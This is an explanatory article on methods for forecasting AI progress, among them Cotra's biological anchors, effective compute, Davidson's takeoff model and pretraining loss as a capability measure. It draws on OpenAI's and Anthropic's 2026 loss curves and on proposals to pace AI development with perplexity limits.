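F is the number of FLOP the system uses per second of activity at human speed, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples it needs, which grows with its size. H is the horizon length, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. This is about a second's worth of data for predicting the next word, but might be years' worth for running a company.

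Cotra's example is a system that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Suppose it needs 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP a second, and judging how well it learns takes an hour of play, or 3,600 seconds. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, training it would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples. That requires about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which Cotra priced at $200 million in 2020.

Training compute is proportional to horizon length, so a horizon a thousand times as long requires a thousand times as much compute. Cotra called horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. The case for long horizons is that transformative AI would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among whole lives, so a developer might also have to watch a system for months or years to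 see whether it had become a better learner.

A trainer can reward promising steps without waiting for the final result. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution only had to find a compact recipe for a brain. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so a developer might need to search for only 750 million numbers. Cotra was sceptical, partly because the mouse genome is about the same size. If the anchor were right, a system that learns new games would have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020, but researchers had tried to build systems that learn this way without much success.

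### From a requirement to a date

To turn a requirement into a date, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford it. A simplified version for the medium-horizon anchor uses these central assumptions:

- A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and the amount doubles every two and a half years.
- The largest training budget is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of US GDP.
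- Better algorithms halve the requirement every two years, until it has fallen a thousandfold.

| Year | Budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10²⁰ | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

Affordable compute exceeds the requirement in about 2044. Cotra's full calculation used a probability distribution over all six anchors instead of a single requirement, which gave a probability for each year, with a median of about 2050.

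The medians of the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, but a forecast based on steady growth turns this wide range of requirements into a much narrower range of dates. If effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, grows tenfold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by three years. If it grows only twofold a year, the same error moves the date by about ten years. The growth rates therefore matter at least as much as the anchors, although the anchors attracted much of the criticism.

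### One ranking for animals and AI systems

Jacob Cannell's *AI Timelines via Cumulative Optimization Power* (2022) proposes that a single rule explains the relative abilities of successful brains and artificial networks: capability rises with the total computation that has gone into learning. That total is the speed of the brain multiplied by the time spent learning for an animal, and the training compute for an AI system.

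The rule can be applied with the estimates above, counting roughly one FLOP a second for each synapse in an animal's brain:

| Animal or AI system | Computation spent on learning |
|---|---|
| Honey bee, a few weeks | 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mouse, two years | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Person, 32 years | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9 × 10²⁶ |

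Much of this order is sensible. Bees rank below mice and mice below people, and AI systems trained with more compute are generally more capable. The rule also led Cannell to a much earlier forecast than Cotra's, with about a 75% chance of AGI by 2032, because on this view a developer needs roughly the computation of one lifetime rather than that of a long evolutionary search.

Under the rule, GPT-3 comes close to an adult human, but Cotra judged it much less useful than a person in virtually every job that depends on language. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading, while a person learns from far less text but also from seeing, moving and talking. The rule treats a FLOP as equally valuable in both kinds of learning.

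The rule could also easily rank an African elephant above humans, because the elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person and lives for decades. Most of the extra neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, so a supporter of the rule could reasonably leave them out. But if researchers decide which neurons to count after seeing which animals seem clever, the ranking is weaker evidence for the rule.

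### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result with less compute. Cotra accounted for this by lowering the compute requirement over time. An alternative is to keep the requirement fixed and measure systems by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year.

Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, it rises by a factor of 36 over two years. Suppose a developer trains one system with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and another with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. With 2024 as the reference year, the newer system's effective compute is 36 × 4 × 10²⁵, or about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The newer system has 4 times the training compute of the older one but 144 times the effective compute. Matching the 2024 system in 2026 would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

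Small disagreements about the yearly gain become very large after a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives an Epoch AI estimate of threefold a year and says that Cotra had assumed about 30%. Here is GPT-6 Astra's effective compute under each assumption, with 2020 as the reference year:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over six years | Effective compute of GPT-6 Astra |
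|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5-fold | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Threefold | 729-fold | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Sixfold | 46,656-fold | 4 × 10³¹ |

If the gain is 30%, GPT-6 Astra is still below the lifetime anchor, the lowest of Cotra's six. If the gain is threefold, it is between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and if the gain is sixfold, it has passed both. So people who agree on Cotra's anchors and on how many FLOP OpenAI used may still disagree about which ones AI has passed.

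### What has to stay fixed

The estimates differ partly because researchers can't observe efficiency directly. They choose a level of performance and compare how much compute older and newer methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), the main source for Cotra's estimate, used AlexNet's accuracy at recognising images. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times less compute to match it than AlexNet had in 2012, a halving about every 16 months.

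A different test can give a very different answer. Suppose that researchers compare the same old and new methods on two tests:

| Test | FLOP with old methods | FLOP with new methods | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 10²² | 5 × 10²¹ | 2-fold |
| Solving competition mathematics | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²³ | 20-fold |

Each gain is correct for its own test but doesn't measure progress in AI as a whole. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten depending on whether the task is easy or hard. Recognising images as well as AlexNet had become an easy task, which helps to explain why Cotra's figure was too low for the most advanced AI systems. The difference between measures is more extreme for training that teaches a system to reason at length, which can greatly improve its mathematics scores while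 hardly changing how well it predicts text.

An algorithm's benefit can also depend on the amount of compute used in training. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example about "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each input. The design might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. An algorithm discovered years ago can therefore become more valuable simply because training runs have grown.

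Davidson shows that a company's estimate of its algorithmic progress can depend on the amount of compute at which it compares algorithms. Suppose the company trains a system with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the 2026 algorithms at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, it might find that the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a gain of only 2.5-fold. The larger figure suits forecasts in which compute keeps growing, and the smaller one suits forecasts in which only the algorithms improve.

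One advantage of holding performance fixed is that researchers only have to know when two AI systems are equally capable. An ordinal scale is enough for this, because changing the spacing between its levels doesn't change the measured gain in effective compute. But researchers still have to choose the scale, because two systems that score the same on one test may score very differently on another. Effective compute therefore still depends on a measure of capability, even though it was attractive as a way to avoid arguments about how to measure capability.

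### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) had earlier used effective compute to forecast how quickly AI would go from doing some human work to doing all of it. As Scott Alexander describes it on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model starts from an estimate that training AI to do every job would take about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. It then estimates how much less compute would be enough for 20% of jobs, weighted by their economic value.

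Nobody had direct evidence of the size of this gap, so Davidson used rough comparisons. AI systems of the time had been trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP and seemed far from doing 20% of jobs, which suggested that the gap was at most nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Brain size differs by less than one order of magnitude between more and less able people, which suggested a much smaller gap. Davidson settled on a range of one to nine orders of magnitude, with four as the most likely value. With a gap of four, AI that could do 20% of jobs would need about 10³¹ FLOP.

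If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take four years to increase by four orders of magnitude. In Davidson's model this takes about three years, and much more capable AI follows within another year. Progress speeds up because impressive AI attracts investment and because AI does an increasing share of the research.

An example shows how powerful the second effect could be. Suppose that 20,000 researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can do their jobs, further improvements may be 100 times as hard, so the next doubling would take 4 million researcher-years. But a company with enough computers to train such an AI system could also run many copies of it. If the training run used 10³² FLOP over four months, a tenth of the same computers could run about 100 million copies, which would do those 4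 million years of work in about two weeks.

That calculation assumes that nothing else holds the copies up. In reality they would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips. Davidson represents such bottlenecks with a formula that economists use for combining different inputs. A simple version with two equally important kinds of work is:

output = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here A is the work that AI can do, B is the work that it can't speed up, and both start at 1. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5. If A rises to 100, output rises only to about 3.3, and it can't exceed 4 however large A becomes. This limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, because less work remains in B. It is also higher when ρ is closer to zero.

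Davidson's median date for AI that can do every job was 2043. According to Alexander, the speed-up near the end remained under most changes to the model's settings, but the date changed easily. The conversion from compute to jobs is the least certain part. A gap of one order of magnitude would have very different implications from a gap of nine, and more data on training compute alone would not narrow that range. Narrowing it would require observing which jobs AI systems can do at each level of training compute.

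### How the forecasts have held up

Alexander revisited Cotra's report in the February 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective cited above. By then, a median date in the 2050s looked much too late. Alexander relied on an analysis by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with what happened between 2020 and 2025. Both had been fairly close on how much companies would spend and how far prices would fall. The largest error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%.

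Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Their underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference, measured in logarithms because growth rates multiply. At 3.6-fold a year, going from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor would take about 20 years. At 10.7-fold, it would take about 11 years, until the early 2030s. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the forecast moved to 2030.

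Cotra had acknowledged spending the least time on algorithmic progress, and had deliberately set the estimate below what the available studies suggested. Those studies looked at narrow tasks that researchers could optimise directly, so Cotra expected slower progress on transformative AI. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out before the retrospective that the model treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers. If Cotra had used a range for each rate, the forecast would have given a higher probability to early dates.

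Alexander counts the corrected date as a success for the method, because changing one or two inputs brings it into line with current opinion. That is weak evidence, since current opinion could also be wrong. A comment published on Astral Codex Ten suggests instead that forecasters adjust their inputs until the date sounds reasonable. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress in 2020, some other input might have changed to compensate. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* describes a similar difficulty in its author's own work, where different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The author stated this in the introduction and concentrated on mapping possible pathways.

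METR's results don't show which of the three anchors is right, because METR and Cotra mean different things by "horizon". METR measures the length of task that a finished system can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience needed to judge a change during training. A system trained mostly with short horizons might still finish long tasks, as Cotra noted. The retrospective mixes up the two meanings when it argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and yet are not AGI.

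### Small training runs at the frontier

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the company's internal data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed it had used much more.

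The statement covers most but not all of the models. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest systems may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. BackslashN adds that Anthropic has confirmed that the figure includes training after pretraining, so it doesn't leave out a large amount of reinforcement learning.

According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan considers total training compute a much poorer guide to a system's capability than its pretraining loss, because better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Kaplan also thinks that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. In that case, a chart of the largest training runs would eventually level off while AI kept improving.

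It has also become harder to decide what to count as training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining once accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers now also use AI systems to write training data, and they train small systems to imitate large ones. If a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large system and then 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small one to copy it, counting only the second figure understates the compute behind the small system by a factor of about 100.

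Training compute also leaves out the computation that a finished system uses to do a task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes tests in which it raised the usual limits on that computation. The systems could then solve harder tasks, and the apparent speed of progress changed too. Two copies of the same system have the same training compute, but one may be considerably more capable if it can use more computation on each task.

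### Why compute still limits research

AI developers still need large amounts of compute, which Kaplan calls perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Besides the final training run, they use it to search for better algorithms, usually by trying many ideas that fail, to produce training data, and to run reinforcement learning. Finding algorithms that help only at large scale takes especially large amounts of compute, because small experiments can make them look useless.

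Anthropic trains most of its systems with modest runs, but its spending on compute is still growing about fourfold each year. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so the total doesn't show how much research depends on compute.

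*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would come about a year later if, starting in January 2027, AI companies could use only 15% of their compute to make AI more capable. The estimate depends on how well better ideas can replace experiments, the same uncertainty that Davidson's ρ represents.

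Compute may be more useful to forecasters as a driver of progress than as a measure of capability. A forecaster can reasonably expect a company with four times as much research compute to make faster progress, but still needs a separate measure of how capable the company's AI systems have become.

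## Prediction loss as a measure of capability

Prediction loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, because it measures what an AI system has learned rather than the compute used to train it. It applies to pretraining, the stage in which the system learns to predict text. Developers then use other methods, such as reinforcement learning, to make the resulting base model good at answering questions and doing tasks.

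### How to calculate it

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the base model the words "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for each token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. Here is the calculation with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token:

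| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 5% | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 20% | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 2% | 3.91 |
| **Average** | | | **2.84** |

The average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 0 would mean that the base model was certain of every word and always right. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. It is about 17 here, so the base model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 17 equally likely words. Testers use held-out text, which is text excluded from the training data by the developer, so that the base model can't do well by memorising it.

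A good predictor can also compress text. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. A million tokens of computer code would fit into about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91, and about 144 kilobytes at a loss of 0.80. Loss therefore measures compressed file size on a ratio scale, but equal reductions in file size need not be equal gains in capability.

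Prediction loss can barely change when a model becomes much more capable, because loss gives every token the same weight. Suppose a program is 1,000 tokens long and works only if five of them are right. If a base model's probability of getting each of those five right rises from 50% to 95%, the chance that the program works rises from 3% to 77%, but the average loss falls by only 0.003 nats per token.

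Loss depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose one base model always gives the right token a probability of 51%. Its best guess is always right, but its loss is 0.67. A second model gives the right token a probability of 90% in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth it gives the right token only 10% and strongly favours a wrong one. Its average loss is lower, at 0.33, although it makes more mistakes. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between AI systems.

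### Scaling laws

Researchers nevertheless rely on loss because they can predict it. A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the size of an AI system and the amount of data used to train it. The best-known version, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because some text is unpredictable. For example, no amount of training would let a base model predict whether a stranger's favourite colour is blue or green.

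Epoch AI uses the values A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 0.30 above the floor. Of this, 0.05 comes from its limited size and 0.25 from its limited data. A system with 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens would have needed the same compute but had a loss of 0.25 above the floor.

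The next table uses the same values, with 20 tokens of training data for each parameter:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 10²² | 0.40 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10²⁴ | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 10²⁶ | 0.10 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the loss above the floor. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the loss above the floor halves every two years. Each reduction is therefore smaller than the last, so a graph of loss over time flattens even if the AI systems are becoming much more useful.

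### The Direct Approach

Forecasters who use loss still need a threshold. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a way to find one, called the Direct Approach. If an AI system could write scientific papers that experts couldn't distinguish from real ones, it could probably do much of the work of a scientist, which would transform the economy. The Direct Approach estimates how low the loss would have to be for a system to write such papers, and how much compute it would take to reach that loss.

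The method uses the loss above the floor to calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell whether a human or the AI system wrote it. The judge knows how likely each is to choose any given word. If the system's loss is 0.1 above the floor, each token of a human text multiplies the odds that a human wrote it by about 1.1 on average, so a judge who starts with even odds will reach odds of 10 to 1 after about 23 tokens. If the system imitates people better and its loss is only 0.01 above the floor, the judge will need about 230 tokens.

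Real judges need more text than the ideal judge, so Epoch AI multiplies the ideal judge's 23 tokens by a "slowdown factor". The factor's median is 53.1, which gives about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages.

The threshold can be calculated from the length of a scientific paper. Epoch AI estimates that an average paper has about 5,600 tokens, but allows for requirements from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 21,000. If a human judge needs 21,000 tokens, an ideal judge needs about 400, so the loss has to be about 0.006 above the floor. Under the scaling law above, reaching that loss takes about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

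The slowdown factor is the least supported step. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective part of the calculation, because there were no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can recognise machine-written text. Its values came from a poll of Epoch's own staff. Here is how much the choice matters if everything else stays the same:

| Slowdown factor | Loss above the floor | Training FLOP |
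|---|---|---|
| 9.84 (15th percentile) | 0.001 | 5 × 10³⁹ |
| 53.1 (median) | 0.006 | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 290 (85th percentile) | 0.03 | 4 × 10²⁹ |

The required compute changes by a factor of about ten billion. Worse judges lead to earlier forecasts, because a less capable AI system can fool them.

The scaling law is better supported, but the method extends it far beyond the training runs used to estimate it, so small errors in the law become very large errors in the requirement. Epoch AI gives β a standard deviation of 0.05, and lowering β by that amount raises the requirement in this example about ten-million-fold. The law also describes internet text, while the threshold concerns scientific papers.

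Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper limit, since developers may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than imitating human writing. It therefore reduces the estimates, for example from 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 10³² FLOP. With added assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms, Epoch AI's forecasting model gave transformative AI a 57% chance of arriving by 2030. The median was 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI presented these dates as the result of a well-informed extrapolation, not as its overall view.

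### OpenAI's published record

AI companies rarely publish their loss figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist released on November 22, 2026, reports losses for 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all of them on the same held-out sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest systems below 0.8.

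*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss started to fall substantially with GPT-5.3.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The record also includes an unreleased OpenAI system, which they left out of the fit.

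Under the scaling law, steady growth in compute should make loss fall more slowly over time, which doesn't match this pattern. Either OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining began to grow much faster, the earlier period was unusually slow, or something is wrong with the measurements.

There is good evidence that the earlier period was unusually slow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a base model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research that had built up, and then trained several larger systems in quick succession on computers it already had. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this is right, but considers it the explanation that any alternative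 must improve on, and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

Two features of the record fit this account. First, GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a system from early 2025, so part of the improvement in 2026 only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached. Second, progress was uneven. The loss fell by about 0.2 in the four years after GPT-3.5, an average of 0.05 a year, but the early rate was less than half this average and the recent rate was about three times the average, as one would expect if a delay had pushed several years of progress into one.

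If OpenAI is catching up, the fall in loss should slow down once it has used its backlog of research. If AI has started to speed up the research itself, the fast pace could last. There is no sign of a slowdown yet, because the unreleased system has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which could show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

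The measurements could also be misleading. According to Mowshowitz, Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern. Recent AI systems may also have trained on a larger share of code, which would lower their loss on code more than their loss on other text.

Whatever caused the break, the new trend cannot continue for long. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.8 to zero in about five years, and a base model would then predict every token of OpenAI's code with certainty. The decline has to slow before then because programmers make some choices that nobody could predict.

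### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and discussing the measure's drawbacks. Loss describes the base model, so it doesn't measure anything a system learns later from reinforcement learning, including how to solve science problems and write code.

The effect is large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, lists the losses of four OpenAI systems next to their scores on a capability index called the AECI. The AECI appears to use nearly the same scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For example, o1 scores 142.5 on the AECI and 142.7 on the ECI.

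| System | Reasoning system | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four systems, so a forecaster who ranked them by loss would put it first, but it ranks third on the index, 12 points below o3.

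The pattern also appears at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

The table contains some evidence in favor of loss as a measure. Of the two systems without extensive training in reasoning, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss may therefore be a good measure of what pretraining contributes, even though it is a poor measure of the finished system. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong an AI system will be after pretraining.

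A forecaster would like to know how much of AI progress loss misses. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this with 19 open-weight reasoning systems, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a system's ECI score from two things, the loss of its base model and the date when the finished system came out:

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

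The number c is the yearly rise in score among systems with the same loss. It was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight systems as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

The equation fits the scores well, with an R² of 0.90. Ivanov calculated the losses on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all written after the systems' training data ended, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This weakens the concern that OpenAI's graph is misleading because it uses only code, although Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's systems. Restricting the sample to one developer could change the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the margin of error each time.

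The 6.9 points may not all come from reinforcement learning, because the release date stands in for everything that improved over time and doesn't show up in the loss. If developers of open-weight systems have increasingly optimised for particular benchmarks, part of the yearly gain reflects better test scores without an equal gain in capability.

The share may sometimes be higher at the leading companies. In the roughly 11 months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. That rise was faster than the usual trend for the whole frontier, but those months included the switch to reasoning systems, which may have been an unusually large step. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning systems, so it excludes that step.

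The same loss can therefore correspond to many levels of capability. At Ivanov's rate, a conversion from loss to ECI points that was right in January 2025 would give scores about 10 points too low by July 2026. The Direct Approach has the same weakness because it estimates when pretraining alone could produce AI that writes like a scientist, and a system could get there earlier with reinforcement learning.

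### Comparing different companies

Neither Pachocki's nor Kaplan's figures show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better base models. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens in different ways, using programs called tokenizers. Suppose that two base models are equally good at predicting a file of 1,000 characters:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 400 | 320 |
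| Total loss for the file | 320 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Loss per character | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Company B seems far behind on loss per token, but only because it uses fewer, longer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference. Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company's graph may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's loss looks too high compared with GPT-4's, and the tokenizer accounts for some of the apparent lack of progress after GPT-4. But the change came long before 2026, so it can't explain why the loss began to fall so quickly then.

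Differences in the text are harder to correct. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, and repetitive code is easier to predict. According to oaoage, Anthropic holds that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. The slopes can also depend on the text. If OpenAI's code has twice as much left to learn per token as Anthropic's, the same improvement in a base model could make OpenAI's curve fall twice as fast.

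A single average can also hide differences between kinds of text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) note in *Paloma* that testers commonly report one perplexity for held-out data that contains many varieties of language. Their benchmark measures perplexity separately on 546 of these. If a test is half routine code and half original mathematics, a base model's overall loss falls whether the model improves at both or only at the routine code.

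A shared test would solve part of the problem. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a reasonable third party could fairly easily create one for all the leading companies. The third party would probably have to keep the test text secret, since a company could otherwise train its model on that text and lower the loss without making the model better at predicting other text.

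### When a company has a reason to change the number

Pachocki published the record partly to support a proposal that AI companies agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. A company near such a limit would benefit from making its model's loss look higher than it is.

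Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a very capable AI system that never uses the letter Z. Such a system could surely be built, but if its base model gives Z a probability of zero, the model's perplexity is infinite on any text containing Z, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

A company wouldn't need to go that far. Suppose that one token in a hundred contains a Z and that the base model gives each of these a probability of one in a billion. Each such token adds about 21 to the total loss, which raises the average loss per token by about 0.2. That would make one of OpenAI's newest systems look about as weak as GPT-3.5, although the system would still be good at almost everything.

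Auditors would easily notice a missing letter, but they might not notice subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and could briefly train the system further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They also describe cases where it would be hard to tell whether a company was cheating, such as when it trains its system to predict several tokens at once or uses unusual data that happens to make its predictions worse. Kaplan's reply, as oaoage summarises it, raises the similar problem that companies can change the number through how they organise training or format the test.

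Even a company that measured its loss honestly could respond to a limit on it by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could be more dangerous. Ivanov estimates that, if the results for open-weight systems carry over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. This estimate assumes that progress outside pretraining would continue at its present pace. That progress could speed up if researchers moved over from pretraining, or slow down if reinforcement learning needs ever better base models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

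A regulatory limit based on prediction loss could give companies a reason to make their losses look high, which matters to forecasters as well as regulators. OpenAI's past losses date from before any limit existed, so the company had little reason to make them look high. If a limit comes into force, later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, and a curve that levels off might mean that progress has slowed or only that companies have changed what they train for.

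### Pachocki's case for the measure

Pachocki argues that the many techniques used to build modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict or compress a very large amount of data. On this view, reinforcement learning brings out what the base model has learned, so anyone trying to understand where AI is going should follow how quickly models get better at prediction.

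This argument concerns the source of a system's abilities, not how many of them a developer has brought out, so the examples of o3 and GPT-4.5 don't refute it. They show that bringing out a system's abilities can add as much to its score as years of better pretraining. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, yet GPT-5.2 Pro scored 29 points higher on the ECI.

Loss also has practical advantages. Testers can calculate it on the same text for GPT-3.5 and for the newest systems, whereas benchmarks saturate within a few years. Nobody has to write questions, time human workers or assume a curve that links ability to success. Because loss reflects gains from better algorithms, Tenobrus, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

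According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they leave out progress after pretraining, they have no direct connection to tests of what an AI system can do, and nobody knows the floor, which is the loss of the best possible predictor. Without knowing the floor, it is hard to judge how much progress remains. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.7, the fall from 0.91 to 0.80 covered about half of the distance from GPT-4 to the floor. If the floor is 0.3, it covered less than a fifth.

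The missing connection between loss and abilities is a greater problem for forecasting. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A forecaster might correctly predict that the loss will reach 0.7 in a particular year, but would still need other evidence to say what a system with that loss could do.

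## How the measure decides which trend fits the record

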